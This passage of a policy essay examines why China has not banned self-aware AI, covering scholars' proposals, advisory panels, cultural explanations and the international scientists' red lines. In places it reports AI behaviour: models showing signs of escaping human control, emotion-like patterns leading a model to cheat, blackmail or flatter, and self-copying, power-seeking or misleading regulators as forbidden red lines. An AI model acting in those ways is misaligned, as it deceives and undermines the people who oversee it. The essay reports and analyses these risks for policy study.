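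The leadership does listen to some criticism of AI. Pan Helin (盘和林), an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warned that local governments were blindly backing fashionable industries and creating overcapacity. Tan Tieniu, who once lectured the legislature's standing committee on AI, said that provinces that duplicated one another's projects would end up with bad debts. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. These critics wanted the money spent better. Zhu Songchun complains that the field is lively on the surface and chaotic underneath, and he wants more basic research on general AI. Chinese AI sceptics therefore often want the country to build a different kind of AI, or to build the same kind in fewer places.

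Economic growth is a documented motive for promoting AI, and a plausible reason for policymakers to ignore Jiang's advice on cost-cutting robots or Wang and Zhang's objections to the intelligent knife. It is a poor reason to reject Zhao's original cap, because that cap would let companies keep every useful machine. Growth would be a good reason to reject the cap only if it also ruled out general AI, as Zhao's latest version does.

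### A danger that seemed remote

Officials may have thought there was nothing to ban. In April 2025, Fudan University's *ASI*, subtitled "Minority Report", called for people to treat superintelligence as an approaching problem and conceded that only a minority already did. It gives no figures, and a group may like to see itself as a minority, but the claim is consistent with much of what Chinese scientists said after AlphaGo.

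The lawyer Liu Yanhong (刘艳红) put this view most sharply in her 2019 paper *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Studies"), which attacked colleagues who had begun to write about punishing robots. Many of them started from a 2015 case in which an industrial robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany. Liu said the robot was ordinary automatic equipment, and that by the same reasoning a tractor that injured a farmer would also raise questions of AI law. Others counted cash machines as AI, though China had used them since 1987. She was equally critical of those who took the talking robot Sophia seriously. Saudi Arabia had granted Sophia citizenship, which Liu considered a publicity stunt.

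Liu Yanhong thought that laws written for a machine with its own will would go unused. Even the wisest emperors of antiquity, she wrote, did not legislate against drunk driving, and if scholars wanted to prepare for every imaginable being, they might as well draft laws for aliens. She also found such laws paradoxical, because a machine with its own will that was cleverer than people would not accept the laws they had written for it, and might be considering what laws to make for people.

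She was attacking lawyers and did not mention Zhao, Jiang or Liu Yidong. Her paradox supports Zhao's argument, since he also expects a super-AI to delete any code of conduct. A cap binds the engineers, who can be fined or imprisoned, and it has to bind them before the machine exists. Her point about sleeping laws is more damaging, though China's ban on human cloning was also a law of that sort, made when nobody had cloned a person. But Dolly the sheep had already shown how human cloning might be done, and in 2019 there was no comparable precedent for machine self-awareness.

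This explanation has since weakened. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 listed self-awareness among future risks, and an essay in Qiushi has warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human control. *人工智能意识前沿* ("The Frontier of AI Consciousness", 2026), a policy note from ShanghaiTech University, finds no firm evidence that any model has felt experience, but it describes a real and growing danger in how models function. It cites work by Anthropic on 171 internal patterns that correspond to emotions and can lead a model to cheat, blackmail or flatter. People who advise on policy can therefore take machine minds seriously and still conclude that regulation should target behaviour.

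Some scientists and lawyers are on record as saying that self-aware general intelligence is remote, and this view probably helped keep a ban off the agenda in 2019. It cannot explain much about policy in 2026. In the People's Daily conversation with Zeng, Peng Fei said that people were very enthusiastic about general AI but full of misgivings about superintelligence. A government with that attitude would want to move toward superintelligence by developing general AI, and decide later where to stop.

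### Proposals without an agency, a test or a penalty

A civil servant would not know how to act on Zhao's proposal, which is addressed to a world government, contains no penalty, and, as Qin complained, includes no test for self-awareness in a machine. Jiang and Wei Yidong were no more specific.

The texts clearly have these gaps, but it is less clear that the gaps explain why the proposals have had little effect on policy. Chinese officials routinely adopt vague principles. Vagueness can keep a proposal out of a binding regulation, but it is hardly an obstacle to a declaration. The experts who demanded permanent human control in 2021 could just as easily have added a sentence against self-aware machines.

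Detailed proposals have also had little effect. Liu Yidong specified licences, lifetime bans and a code on every publication. The model law of 2023 has numbered articles and gives officials 45 days to decide on a permit, with a possible ten-day extension. Neither has become law. The ethics reviews resemble part of what Liu, a historian of science, asked for, but medical committees had reviewed experiments for decades, and officials could have copied them instead. Since even the lawyers' detailed drafts have not been enacted, a philosopher's failure to get a law passed is less surprising than it might seem.

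### Who advises the government

The scholars who want limits mostly teach philosophy or history. The people the government consults about AI are more often engineers, lawyers and public policy specialists. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), by an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a panel held in Beijing in March 2024 that gives a good idea of who they are. The panelists included Xue Lan, a counsellor of the State Council; Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI; and Li Hang (李航), head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The moderator, Zhou Zhonghe (周忠和), studies evolution and belongs to the national political advisory body.

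They did worry about AI's risks. Zhang said he had heard that 95 per cent of research spending on nuclear plant equipment went into safety, and asked whether AI should not spend 10 or 15 per cent, since it too might lead to human extinction. He was asking for more safety funding, whereas a philosopher with the same fear might ask why anyone should build such AI at all. Xue wanted developers to keep sharing their models openly and the state to regulate how people used them, so as to prevent abuse. Li's first reaction to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was that his own team had to work faster.

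Sun Xiaoxia (孙笑侠) (2026), a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, argues in *中国人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation") that "risk anxiety" should not lead the coming AI law. He divides the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into its two characters. *Neng* (能) is what a system can do, and *zhi* (智) is how well it understands and judges. He thinks most present danger comes from systems with a lot of *neng* and too little *zhi*. In his view, the law should match both to the task. A program that transcribes speech needs little judgement, while one that helps to diagnose patients must meet strict standards for both. He wants applications to come first, and regulation to change as systems mature.

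Sun says worried people misjudge probability because they imagine bias, unemployment, loss of privacy and superintelligence all arriving together. If three independent risks each have a 10 per cent chance, all three will happen only once in a thousand cases. That is correct, but a regulator has to worry about any of them, and the chance of at least one is 27 per cent. If one of the three is the end of human control, it would matter even if the other two never happened.

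Sun also disagrees with Zhao, whom he does not mention, about which machines are safer. He considers the ability to reflect on and correct one's own judgement the true sign of *zhi*, and he would want more of it in a hospital. Zhao thinks the danger begins when a machine reflects on itself. Their views are partly compatible, because a program could notice that it has misread a scan without asking whether finding tumours is worthwhile. But a law based on Sun's principle would reward developers for moving towards self-examination, and would need a separate provision to set a limit.

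The membership of these panels and drafting groups is on record, but the members' influence is mostly inferred, because holding a seat doesn't show that anyone followed their advice. Zeng, an engineer who sat on the government's own expert committee, signed the call for a pause, but no pause followed. His example suggests that access, though it may be necessary, isn't enough for a proposal to succeed when it would hold up development. The historians Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu are not complete outsiders either, since they work for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which advises the state on science policy.

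### Song Bing's account of the traditions

Song offers a cultural explanation of why Chinese thinkers panic less about AI than Western ones. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put human beings at the top of the universe. In the *Book of Changes*, people stand between heaven and earth and flourish by fitting in with both. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital being with superior powers would not seem out of place. The *Book of Changes* also teaches that everything changes, and Buddhists add that nothing lasts, so an uncertain future is normal and does not need fixing. All three traditions also tell people to begin by improving themselves. On that view, a dangerous AI would result from its makers' greed and quarrels, which a ban would not change.

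Song knows these philosophers well, and her account is valuable as a description of their mood. It is weaker as an explanation of policy, partly because of evidence she provides herself. She says that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. Official texts on AI support this, since they put people at the centre and demand that humans stay in command, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI as a neighbour. She also reports that Confucians are alarmed about robots that look after the old, because care within the family is the foundation of their ethics.

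The link from the classics to Chinese AI policy is the least well supported of these explanations. Zhao draws his prohibition from the same book that Song credits with calming people down, so the tradition can support both conclusions and does not determine which one people reach. The United States and Europe have no tradition of Daoist immortals to reassure them, and they have not banned self-aware AI either. The classics may still affect which arguments sound natural to a Chinese audience, and an argument for harmony with machines may be easier to publish than a demand to forbid them.

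### The red lines that scientists agreed on

One set of limits did reach a wider audience. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on the worst dangers of AI. Xue, Zhang, Li and Zhou all attended the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, according to Bit Wise. The participants drew up a statement on red lines, agreeing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take action to increase its power unduly. No system should carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Nor should any system be able to keep misleading its makers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

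These red lines limit behaviour, so engineers can put a model on an isolated computer, give it the means to copy itself and see whether it does, without deciding whether it has a self. A company can keep developing its model as long as the model doesn't cross the lines. The Chinese and American participants could also sign the same text without agreeing about consciousness or world government. Later meetings built on these limits. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to prepare together for emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

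China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, published six months after the Beijing meeting, contained something very like the meeting's list, including a warning about systems that copy themselves and seek power. The timing suggests influence, and some of the scientists had the connections to exert it, but the similarity could also have arisen independently, because researchers in the field tend to share concerns and had written about self-copying and power-seeking for years. Chinese experts had already put the demand that AI always stay under human control in the ethical norms of 2021, two years before the first meeting, so that demand cannot have come from the dialogues.

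The scientists in Venice called AI safety a global public good, an idea that Chinese participants may have brought to Venice rather than learned there. Dong lists the same phrase as China's own position in the contest to define AI risk, and Yang Qingfeng and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Shanghai AI Laboratory with the phrase in its title.

Better evidence of influence would be a drafter's account of where a clause came from, or a distinctive borrowed expression such as "ruinous knowledge" or "existential upgrades". The official provisions on control use neither expression. They do include self-awareness, which the scientists left off their list. Zhao warned about self-awareness, but so did Wei Hui, and an official who had never heard of either of them could have taken the idea from *I, Robot*.
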